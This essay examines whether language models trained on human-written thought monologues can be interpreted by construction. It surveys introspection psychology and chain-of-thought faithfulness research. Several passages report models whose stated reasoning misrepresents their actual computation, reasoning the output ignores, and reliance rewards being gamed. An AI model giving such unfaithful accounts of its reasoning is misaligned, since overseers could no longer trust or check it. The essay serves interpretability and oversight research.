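The output model may also rely too heavily on the monologues, because it learns how far to rely on them from how accurate the writers were. If the writers almost never make mistakes with small numbers, the output model learns that when a monologue ends in 12, the answer is nearly always 12. In use, it reads the monologue model's work instead, and if that model gets one sum in ten wrong, the output model will repeat most of those errors. Developers could reduce the problem by training the output model on generated monologues while leaving the monologue model unchanged. The output model could then learn when to discount a monologue,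 without any training pressure on the monologues themselves.

Finally, separate training protects the monologue but doesn't make the output model use it. In *rats s shortform*, the person who received the explanation about optimisation accepted it but still expected a model's stated thoughts to drift from its actual ones as reinforcement learning became more powerful. This person proposed an intermediate format that the model depends on more heavily for its computation. The next-word proposal has no such format, because the output model always sees the preceding text as well as the monologue.

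### The argument in five premises

Both proposals aim at a model that is interpretable by construction, meaning that people can read its reasoning because of how developers trained it, without having to analyse the network afterwards. Neither proposal sets out everything this would require. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. People can report the reasoning behind their predictions. If they can't, the writers will supply post-hoc rationalisations, plausible accounts that they compose after reaching the guess by other means, and the monologue model will learn to imitate those. For MIRI's version, the premise concerns the reasoning behind what people write.

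2. The model's output depends on the monologue. The output model could work out 13 from the numbers in the problem and ignore the monologue, in which case p₂(13 | x, m) would be the same for every m. The mouse-over window would then show a thought that had no effect on the word.

3. The monologue reports what the model computes. The monologue model writes "17 − 9 = 8" because a person probably would, and this doesn't guarantee that either network subtracts 9 from 17. Even an output model that relies on the monologue may be responding to something else as well, such as a hint elsewhere in the text that the monologue never mentions.

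4. Performance and cost are acceptable. Developers will hardly adopt a readable system that is much weaker than its competitors, and somebody has to pay for the writers and for all the extra text the system generates.

5. All this survives further training. Developers rarely leave a model as it is after its first training, and if they go on to reward the joined system for good answers, the pressure that separate training was meant to remove will return.

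The premises can fail independently, and some failures do less damage than others. Suppose a writer guesses 13 by instinct and then makes up a calculation to explain it. The monologue misreports the writer's thinking, but if the output model can't find the answer by itself and takes it from the calculation, the calculation is part of how the system actually reached 13. Invented reasons would still be poor training data when they leave out something the writer's instinct relied on, because the model would learn to write steps that don't lead to the right word.

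## Whether people can report how they predict

Both proposals need writers who can report the reasoning behind what they predict or write. How well people do this depends on when they put their thoughts into words, and for whom. They can think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind as they work, explain a choice after making it, or select and arrange their thoughts so that a stranger can follow them. The evidence that people report their reasoning accurately is much better for thinking aloud than for explaining afterwards.

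### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their experiments, they changed something that might influence people's answers and then asked them why they had answered as they did.

One of these experiments resembles next-word prediction. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. They expected this pair to make "Tide" a more likely answer. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it. When the researchers asked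 directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But these reports didn't match the actual influence, because for some words nobody reported any, and for others far more students reported an influence than the pairs had probably affected.

In another experiment, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

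Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually work out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would. They asked 152 students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without two descriptive passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that the students reported. Students who had read the passages still thought the passages had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. On this view, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is also obvious.

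The experiments are limited because Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The influences they tested were also often only part of the cause. Since 10% of students gave the expected answers without any cue, a student who attributed his answer to his mother's detergent may have been right about the main reason. Nisbett and Wilson also didn't interrupt anyone mid-thought, so they accepted that their results didn't rule out accurate reports under other conditions.

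### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a theory of those conditions. People can report the information they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. If it is in words, they only have to say it, and if it is an image, they first have to put it into words. Neither should change the course of their thinking. But if someone asks for information they would not otherwise attend to, such as their motives, they have to produce it, and this can change how they do the task.

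According to this theory, Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave wrong answers because they were asked about things they had never attended to, so they inferred an answer instead of remembering one. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the two papers as typical of opposite positions on introspection. But for someone collecting monologues, they are largely compatible, because most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from questions asked after the event.

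*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) tested the theory by combining 94 studies of nearly 3,500 people. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did, with an average correlation of −0.03. Describing or explaining their thoughts did improve their performance.

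Some results differ from the average. *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) found that thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. An experiment with four other tasks found that thinking aloud changed accuracy in simple addition and in choosing between two gambles. In the same experiment, people who reported their thoughts afterwards forgot or made up a substantial part of them in all four tasks.

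The meta-analysis measured whether talking disturbs a task. It supports thinking aloud as a way to collect monologues, but doesn't show that the monologues would be complete, because people can leave out most of what determined their answer even when talking doesn't disturb the task.

### Writing for a reader

MIRI's *Visible Thoughts Project* required writers to include thoughts that would let a reader understand the dungeon master's decisions. In one example, the player asks only to get closer to some trees, and the dungeon master writes that the character approaches cautiously. The thoughts give reasons for this caution from both the fictional world and the plot. A dungeon master at a real table would probably describe the cautious approach without thinking through those reasons.

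According to Ericsson and Simon, asking writers for such justifications makes them attend to things they would otherwise have passed over. Sorting thoughts by type gives them another task. The story may well improve, since explaining tends to improve performance, but the thoughts then show how people write when they have to explain themselves, which may differ from how they usually write.

This may not be a problem for training, because the model will also have to write out its thoughts before each passage. It makes sense to give it examples of people doing the same, provided the explanation shapes the passage.

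Unedited thinking aloud can be hard for other people to understand. Ericsson and Simon cite research showing that when people describe something for their own later use, they are brief and refer to things in ways that only they understand. A writer who says "no, the other one, like last time" may be reporting their thoughts accurately, but a reader won't know what they mean. To get readable monologues, developers would have to ask writers for some explanation, which could change the thinking they wanted to record.

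### Which words people can explain

Most people who read "She put the kettle on and made herself a cup of ..." will think of "tea" at once. Nisbett and Wilson repeat the psychologist George Miller's observation that people can give their mother's maiden name immediately but can't say how they came up with it. A writer who has to produce a monologue for "tea" will find more to say, and will probably mention the kettle. The kettle may well have influenced the guess, but the writer has inferred this, just as the students inferred why they had named Tide. If a mention of biscuits two pages earlier also influenced the guess, the monologue will probably leave it out.

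In the marble problem, by contrast, a person who subtracts 9 from 17 has to keep the 8 in mind while adding 5, so they can report it. They may not know how they recalled that 17 − 9 = 8, but a reader can check that step anyway. Following an argument or a plot can also involve such steps. Someone reading a detective story might remember that the thief was left-handed, that only two guests are, and that one of them was on a train at the time. They can then predict the other guest's name and give their reasons.

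Ericsson and Simon note that a mental process tends to become automatic with practice, leaving few or no intermediate steps to report. A writer who has predicted thousands of words might therefore write less informative monologues than a beginner.

MIRI's authors had to invent events as well as reason about them, and invention may be harder to explain. Nisbett and Wilson cite a collection of essays in which almost all the artists and scientists say they don't know where their ideas came from. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled solving a problem as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the solution. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that an author could report what a new event has to achieve and which options they rejected, without knowing why the idea for it came to mind.

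Some words are hard to predict even though no reasoning steps lead to them. For example, a person either remembers the surname of a minor official in a news report or doesn't. Dukakis expected the system to show monologues only for the trickier words, but developers would need to look for words that people can work out, which are only some of the words that models predict poorly.

### People compared with language models

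Even a perfect report of how someone predicts text can only explain predictions as good as that person's. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each token in passages of web text, showing them the correct token after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, did better than every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%. They spent roughly half a minute on each guess, so haste is unlikely to explain the gap.

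Part of the gap between people and models may arise because many tokens are fragments of words, which people aren't used to predicting. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. That comparison is closer to Dukakis's proposal, in which people guess words, but it also excludes many rare names that models know better than people do.

In a second experiment, the researchers estimated the probabilities that people assign, which log loss depends on. Nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 people instead saw two candidates at a time, the actual next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Let h(x) be a person's probability for a token x, and let y be the actual token. All the probabilities add up to 1, so

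h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

For example, suppose "tea", "coffee" and "soup" are the only possible words and "tea" is correct. If a person considers "coffee" 0.6 times as likely as "tea", and "soup" 0.4 times as likely, the ratios 1, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 2, so the person gives "tea" a probability of 1/2, or 0.5. The researchers estimated the full sum from about ten comparisons per passage and found that people did worse than even the small GPT-2. This result is less certain than the first, because players could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

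If writers predicted tokens chosen at random, about seven in ten monologues would accompany a wrong guess. An output model that already predicts better than the writers would learn to give the monologues little weight. Developers could keep only the monologues that led to the right word, but some of those guesses would be lucky. The monologue model would then learn to write confident reasons for words that nobody can work out, and the output model would learn to rely on those reasons.

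Writers who predict worse than a model on average can still help it predict particular words, if they supply a step that the model would miss. Shlegeris and colleagues note that some people outperformed the language models of 2022 on a set of mathematics problems, although o1's results two years later suggest that this advantage shrank quickly. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may predict better than people simply because they store more general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning. A model that knows more surnames than any writer might therefore benefit from seeing how people plan a proof.

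Human monologues seem less able to explain predictions that are better than any person's. If a model predicts a word from patterns that people haven't noticed, no writer can mention those patterns. This is less of a problem for MIRI's version, because its writers were composing text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a person trying to write coherently needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to consider all the plausible ones.

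### Rationalised thoughts and two proposed remedies

Some commenters on MIRI's announcement worried that authors would write post-hoc rationalisations. The risk is obvious when people write down their reasoning after finishing the work, as some mathematicians have done. MIRI asked authors to write the thoughts first, but this determines only the order in which they type. An author could imagine Lior's remark about fire before writing the thought that Morven is a Fire mage.

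Cushman notes in *Rationalization is rational* that people often adopt the reasons they have invented. In a long story, this could make some rationalisations true later. If the author invents Morven's magic to justify one remark and records it as a lasting fact, the magic may determine what happens 100 steps later.

One commenter suggested having one person write the thoughts and another write the next passage, without otherwise communicating. Like the turn-taking that Yudkowsky and his co-author used for the sample, this reveals when the thoughts leave out something the passage needs. It also matches the division between the monologue model and the output model. But the first writer may still imagine a passage and then rationalise it, and the second will make choices that nobody explains, such as turning a magical creature into a centaur. The method makes the thoughts more likely to be useful,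 but it does not ensure that they report anyone's thinking accurately.

Another commenter proposed a contest in which MIRI would hide the thoughts in a finished run and a second team would write new ones to fit the story, earning a reward if it persuaded judges that its thoughts were the originals. If the judges could reliably identify the originals, MIRI would know that the original thoughts contained something a later explanation lacked. If they couldn't, the originals might be rationalisations too, or the second team might just be good at imitation. The commenter doubted their own ability to tell the difference, and the experiment with Updike's novel suggests that judges would struggle, since readers and outsiders gave nearly the same account. Judges may also prefer plausible thoughts, but a true explanation can seem implausible, as it did to the shoppers, who couldn't accept what had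 influenced their choices.

Nisbett and Wilson's method would test the writers more directly. Developers could give half of a group of writers one version of a text and the other half a version that differs in one early detail, such as the biscuits in the story about the kettle. If the detail changes how often the writers guess "tea" but their monologues rarely mention it, the monologues are leaving out something that influenced the guesses. The test needs many writers for each passage, so developers could probably use it only on a small sample of the data, but nobody would have to judge whether a thought sounds sincere.

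## Whether the model's output depends on the monologue

Some commenters on MIRI's announcement objected that thoughts and story might come from unrelated mechanisms. Someone replied that this depends on the order, because the model generates a passage from the text before it. That text includes the thought if the thought comes first, whereas a thought added afterwards is a rationalisation of the passage. Both proposals put the thought first.

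The reply shows only that the output model receives the thought. A network can receive an input and give it almost no weight. Suppose the output model in the marble problem can do the sum without the monologue. After a correct monologue, it gives 13 a probability of 0.95. After a monologue with the slip, which ends in 12, it still gives 13 a probability of 0.90, because it can read 17, 9 and 5 in the problem. This is called a bypass, where the output model works out the word from the preceding text and ignores the monologue.

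If the output model ignored the monologue, people usually wouldn't notice. If nine monologues in ten end in 13, a person who moves the mouse over the 13 will usually see a sum that leads to it, whether or not the output model used that sum. Only the tenth case shows that the model ignored the monologue, because the monologue ends in 12 and the system writes 13 anyway.

The log loss doesn't penalize a bypass either. When the output model followed the monologue even where it was mistaken, the average loss with one sampled monologue was 0.63 bits. With the bypass, it is 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.08 bits. A developer who compared the two output models by their loss would choose the one that ignores the monologue.

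### What a generated monologue can add

In use, the monologue model writes m after reading only the preceding text x. It never sees the next word y. For a given x, the monologue it happens to write therefore has no connection with the word that actually follows in the corpus. If p stands for the true probabilities, the three occur together with probability

p(x, y, m) = p(x) · p(y | x) · p₁(m | x)

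Dividing by the probability of x and m together, which is p(x) · p₁(m | x), gives the probability of the next word for someone who has read both:

p(y | x, m) = p(y | x)

An ideal predictor, one that always gives the true probability, would therefore make the same prediction with or without the monologue.

Real networks are not ideal, so a monologue can still help by supplying a step or a fact that the output model would otherwise miss. A stronger output model misses less, so switching to one may improve the system's predictions while making them depend less on the monologues, which will look the same as before.

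This argument is about predicting text that already exists, so it applies only partly to MIRI's version. Suppose the story so far leaves open whether the shout means a zombie or a dragon. An author who has chosen the zombie records this in the thoughts, so an output model trained on many runs learns that the thoughts indicate what comes next. If the monologue model later generates a thought about a dragon, the output model should write about a dragon, since the history left the choice open and there is no finished story to match. But if the history has already settled the matter, for instance by mentioning Morven's fire magic, the output model can bypass the thought, as in the marble problem.

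### Trust learned from people

Just as the output model can rely too heavily on a monologue's sums, it can rely too heavily on the facts a monologue recalls. Suppose a news report is about to name a minor official, and writers who say they remember the surname are right 80% of the time. The output model learns to give the surname in the monologue a probability of 0.80. Suppose it gives the true surname 0.01 when the monologue names someone else. The monologue model learns to write equally confident recollections, but it knows fewer officials and is right only 10% of the time. The average loss on these words is then

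0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 6.64 = 6.0 bits

An output model that ignored the monologue and gave the true surname a probability of 0.10 would have a loss of only 3.3 bits.

The remedy is again to train the output model on generated monologues, but these contain nothing an ideal predictor could use. A strong output model trained on them would learn to give them little weight, so the training that corrects misplaced trust in the monologue also encourages the model to bypass it. Both problems disappear only if the output model needs the monologue and the monologue is usually right.

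In an early experiment, explanations written by people improved a model's answers much more than another model's imitations of them did. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, paid people to explain the correct answers to several thousand multiple-choice questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The researchers trained one language model, OpenAI's first GPT, to write such explanations from the question and the options. A second model, Google's BERT, then used the question and the explanation to choose an answer. BERT got 63.8% of the questions right without explanations, 72.6% with GPT's explanations, and 89.8% with those written by people.

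The gain of about nine points from GPT's explanations fits the argument about limited predictors. GPT had no more information about the question than BERT did, but it could add what it knew about hamburgers and friends. The human explanations produced a much larger gain mostly because the writers had seen the correct answer, and 58% of their explanations contained it. BERT scored 84.5% with a person's explanation even when the researchers removed the question. Writers in the next-word proposal would presumably not see the next word, so the difference between their monologues and the imitations should be smaller.

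### Cutting and altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model with 175 billion weights relied on its chain of thought in eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, although the figure in the question was still 24%.

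How much the model relied on its chain of thought varied greatly by subject. The chain of thought changed the final answer in more than 60% of cases on a set of algebra problems, but in less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Without any reasoning, the model already answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Both results would be expected if models rely on written reasoning mainly when they can't do without it. A set of logic questions is an exception, because reasoning changed many answers there even though it raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

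To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models and found similar trends in some of them. They also found the measure flawed, because weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question is and so appear to ignore their reasoning. After they corrected for this, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), and they doubted that it measured faithfulness at all.

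A stronger model should need its written reasoning less often. But a model that can answer without the monologue may still use it when it's there, just as a person who can add in their head may still read the total off a piece of paper. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to leave the monologue in place and change its contents.

Jia and Mu (2026) did this with three newer models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer, they counted the error as having spread. The table shows how often this happened on GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

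| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma solved 86.5% of the GSM8K problems and 57.9% of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so it followed its written reasoning more often where it was less accurate. The kind of alteration explains little of this difference. When Jia and Mu changed a number in the reasoning, the error spread in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. On all three collections, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed altered steps more often. The reasoning model rarely followed them, perhaps because reinforcement learning had trained it to check its work.

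These models have at most nine billion weights, so the rates may not hold for the largest models. Some of the errors are also uncertain. In a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, human annotators found that the altered step had led to a wrong answer in 24%, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

A correct answer in this test is not strong evidence that the model bypassed the monologue, because the model may correct the altered step as it continues. Suppose a researcher changes the first step of the marble problem to "17 − 9 = 7", and the model continues with "8 + 5 = 13". The model did not use the altered result, but its answer may still depend on the line it wrote next. A person reading the whole text could see where the correction happened, even though it isn't labeled.

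Reasoning models also write a lot of text that seems to have no effect on their answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* describes an experiment in which researchers kept only the first quarter of each chain of thought, and nearly half of the correct solutions survived. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point where a model settles on its answer and finds that later text has little or no influence, even where the model appears to challenge or recheck its result. A reader who mistook this text for a real check would be too confident in the answer. According to research summarised in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), models similar to o1 solved trivial sums correctly in their first solution more than 92% of the time, yet spent about 40% of their tokens on later solutions.

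Even when the output depends on the text, it may depend only on the last line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test of a model with three billion weights on 150 questions about everyday situations. The model was right 82% of the time when it read a normal chain of thought that ended with the answer. When researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one, the model repeated the wrong answer in 76% of cases. When they corrupted the reasoning just before the answer, its accuracy was 83%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models often copy a false final value, but larger models depend less on the end of the text and more on earlier steps.

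This matters for the next-word proposal because its output model receives a finished monologue. If the monologue ends in "so the next word is 13", the output model can copy the 13 without using the sum. Changing the final number would show that the output depends on the monologue, but not whether the reasoning mattered. That depends on whether the monologue model used the sum to get 13. This model reads the marble problem as it writes, so it could work out 13 internally and write a sum that had no effect on the result.

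### Learning to think before acting

The models in these tests learned to reason in various ways, whereas both proposals rely on imitation. Two experiments in which models learned to imitate thoughts had opposite results.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models to drive. Each model received camera images and text giving the car's speed, recent path and route. It wrote an analysis of the scene, then a planned path for the next three seconds. For the training data, the researchers had GPT-4.1 explain about 50,000 decisions by human drivers. GPT-4.1 could see the path each driver had taken, so its analyses contained information about the correct plan, as the thoughts written by MIRI's authors do.

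The plans hardly depended on the analysis. In simulated driving, the model that wrote an analysis scored 92.4 out of 100, and a model trained to plan without writing anything scored 92.6. A model trained with neither images nor analysis scored 92.5. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the written analysis with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only to 92.2. Training a model without the text about speed, path and route lowered the score much more, to 79.2.

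The models had learned to extend the car's recent movement. The researchers showed this by mirroring the recent path, so that a leftward drift became a rightward one. In every case they inspected by hand, the model correctly argued for one direction and then planned a turn in the other. Rewarding good plans through reinforcement learning didn't restore the connection between the analysis and the plan. People who read only the analysis would have wrongly believed they understood the car's decisions.

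In Hu and Clune (2023), *Thought Cloning*, the agent's actions did depend on its thoughts. It moved through a maze of nine rooms on a computer screen and carried out instructions such as fetching a key or putting a ball next to a box. One part of the agent, the thought generator, wrote a short thought at each step. Another part, the action generator, chose an action from the instructions, everything the agent had seen so far and the current thought. With g for the instructions, o for the observations, t for the thought and a for the action, the loss at each step was

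loss = −2 log p(t | g, o, earlier thoughts) − log p(a | g, o, t)

This setup is the same as in MIRI's plan, except that actions replace story passages and the thoughts get double weight. When the researchers supplied correct thoughts, the agent solved almost all the mazes, including kinds much harder than those in its training data. On those harder kinds, it did considerably worse with its own thoughts. Its actions therefore depended on the content of the thoughts.

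Hu and Clune also used the thoughts to stop the agent before it acted. They forbade certain actions, such as touching red objects or picking up balls, and had a program halt the agent whenever it thought about doing one of them. This prevented almost all the forbidden actions without further training. It worked even when they forbade the agent to pick up the object it had been told to fetch.

However, the thoughts were synthetic. A hand-written program solved a million mazes, and the researchers translated its internal plans into phrases such as "open red door to explore". Apart from a little random noise that the researchers added, every thought helped cause the action that followed it. Human thoughts would be less complete and much more varied. The researchers hoped to train later agents on videos of people talking while they play games, but this experiment doesn't show that agents trained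 on such data would depend on their thoughts in the same way.

Early versions of the agent also relied too heavily on their thoughts, because the researchers had trained the action generator entirely on perfect ones. When the agent had to use its own thoughts, some of which were wrong, it went back and forth between bad plans and never tried anything new. Switching abruptly to generated thoughts during training produced nonsense, so the researchers gradually replaced the perfect thoughts with generated ones until none were left, which worked.

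The most likely reason for the opposite results is that the thoughts differed in how much useful information they added. A car's speed and recent path nearly determine where it will be in three seconds, so the driving models didn't need the analysis. In the maze, the agent sees only a few squares, and its best move depends on which part of a long task it is working on. The action generator gets this information directly from the thought. Human monologues would probably have a similar effect on outputs that depend on a plan, but little effect on outputs that are obvious from the preceding text.

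### Rewarding reliance

Developers could try to train a model to rely on its reasoning by rewarding it whenever damage to the reasoning changes its answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. When the reward depended on how deleting steps affected the answer, models wrote only 316 to 350 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 when only the answer was rewarded. A smaller share of the steps was informative, and the text often never derived the answer explicitly. Models rewarded for changing their answer after a mistake was inserted explored less and corrected themselves less often. This makes the reward easy to earn, since a model that notices the mistake won't follow it.

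These rewards would also change the monologues. The next-word proposal avoids this by training the two models separately. The other option is to keep the rewards unchanged and restrict what the model can see when it answers.

### Answering the question in parts

Another commenter compared MIRI's project with the work of Ought, a research organisation that proposed dividing problems into smaller ones. The intermediate thoughts in Ought's design help solve the problem, whereas MIRI's plan included no check that a predicted thought was relevant to the story.

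Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a version of this idea. One of their questions is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model first writes simpler questions, such as how many members each band had. It then answers each one in a separate context, where it can't see the original question or the other parts. Finally, it rereads the original question along with all the partial answers and gives its conclusion.

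The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method in which the model writes the same kind of questions and answers but sees everything throughout.

| | Chain of thought | Questions and answers in one context | Questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
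| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading cue | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing the reasoning as questions and answers made the model three times as sensitive to mistakes and barely reduced its accuracy. But it didn't protect the model from misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Only separate contexts did, because a model can't use a cue that isn't in its context. They lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still disregard the partial answers in the final step, where it is given the original question again.

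Some of MIRI's thoughts would suit this treatment. A program could ask a model what Lior will worry about if he recognises Morven's voice and knows that Morven is a Fire mage, without telling it about the zombie, so the zombie could not influence the answer. But someone would have to decide which facts each question needs, and it is hard to see how a program could divide up a decision such as what would make the scene more exciting.

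### Hiding the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) went further by removing the question before the model gives its final answer. The model reads the question, writes a chain of thought of limited length, and then has to answer from that chain of thought alone. In the notation of the next-word proposal, p₂(y | x, m) becomes p₂(y | m). The researchers call this bottleneck design "Markovian" because the next output depends only on the current state, which here is the written text.

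No human monologues were involved. The researchers used reinforcement learning, with a reward that compares the trained model with a frozen copy from before training:

reward = ln p(correct answer | new reasoning) − ln p′(correct answer | old reasoning)

Training therefore rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable to a reader who hasn't seen the question. A penalty for departing from the original model's style discourages private codes. The researchers trained a second model for comparison in the same way, but let it see the question when it answered. They then damaged both models' reasoning by deleting tokens, changing characters or digits, and cutting off the beginning or the end. The last column of the table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the bottleneck model lost than the comparison model, averaged over these kinds of damage.

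| Test | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, reasoning only | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 25.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 4.4 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. On the science questions, it didn't lower accuracy and made the model depend much more on its text. On MMLU, it lowered accuracy by 13 points and increased dependence only slightly. On the addition problems, it made almost no difference because both models already needed the text. Changing a fifth of the characters eliminated about half of each model's correct answers, even though one model could still see all 15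 numbers. A model that can't do a task without writing out its reasoning will depend on that text even without a bottleneck.

As training went on, the reasoning that one model wrote for GSM8K problems also made the correct answers more probable to three other models, including the old and much weaker GPT-2. Reasoning written in a code that only the first model understood would probably not have helped them.

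Viteri and colleagues also tried the method on continuous text. Their model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote up to 50 tokens of reasoning, and predicted the next 100 tokens from the reasoning alone. The bottleneck again made the predictions more sensitive to damage to the reasoning. The next-word proposal would need something close to this, but it would demand much more of the writers. In the marble problem, a monologue that ends in "so she has 13" contains everything the output model needs. For "She put the kettle on and made herself a cup of", a natural monologue might be "something hot, so probably tea". An output model that saw only this remark might continue with a verb or a full stop, because the remark doesn't show that the sentence had just reached "a cup of". Writers would have to include enough of the sentence in every monologue for someone who saw only the monologue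 to continue it.

Developers could let the output model see the last few words as well as the monologue. Those words would indicate that a drink comes next, but the model could also predict "tea" from "a cup of" without using the monologue. This compromise would work well for the marble problem, because the last few words are "so she has" and the output model can't see the numbers, so it could get 13 only from the monologue. Even then, as Viteri and colleagues point out about their own design, the model writing the monologue could have computed the answer while processing the question and generated the steps afterwards.

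## Whether the monologue describes the model's computation

The monologue model learns only to imitate the writers. So even a monologue that shapes the output will describe the network's computation correctly only if the network happens to work the way the writer did, or if training makes it do so.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model developed by the company, when it does addition. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "the sum ends in 5". For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to the answer. The graph describes the substitute,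 so they checked such graphs by suppressing groups of features in the real model and seeing whether its output changed as predicted.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the result, combining numbers near 36 and near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, combining numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two routes.

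Other researchers have found models adding in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a part of a model that computes several remainders of a sum at once. For 6 + 8, it computes a remainder of 0 for division by 2 and 4 for division by 5 or 10.

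Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while separately developing the routes that compute them. A monologue model would also learn to explain by imitation, though from examples people had written for that purpose.

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. In both proposals, the model writes the monologue first. If a model wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and then took 95 from those lines, the text would correctly describe the main steps. It would not explain how the network got 15 from 6 and 9, but most people couldn't explain how they do that either. The addition experiment therefore shows that a model can give a fluent but wrong account of its work, but not that it will do so when it does the work in writing.

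Sometimes the human way of thinking matches what the network does. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas and then of Austin. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features. A monologue that mentioned Texas would be true but would leave out these direct connections.

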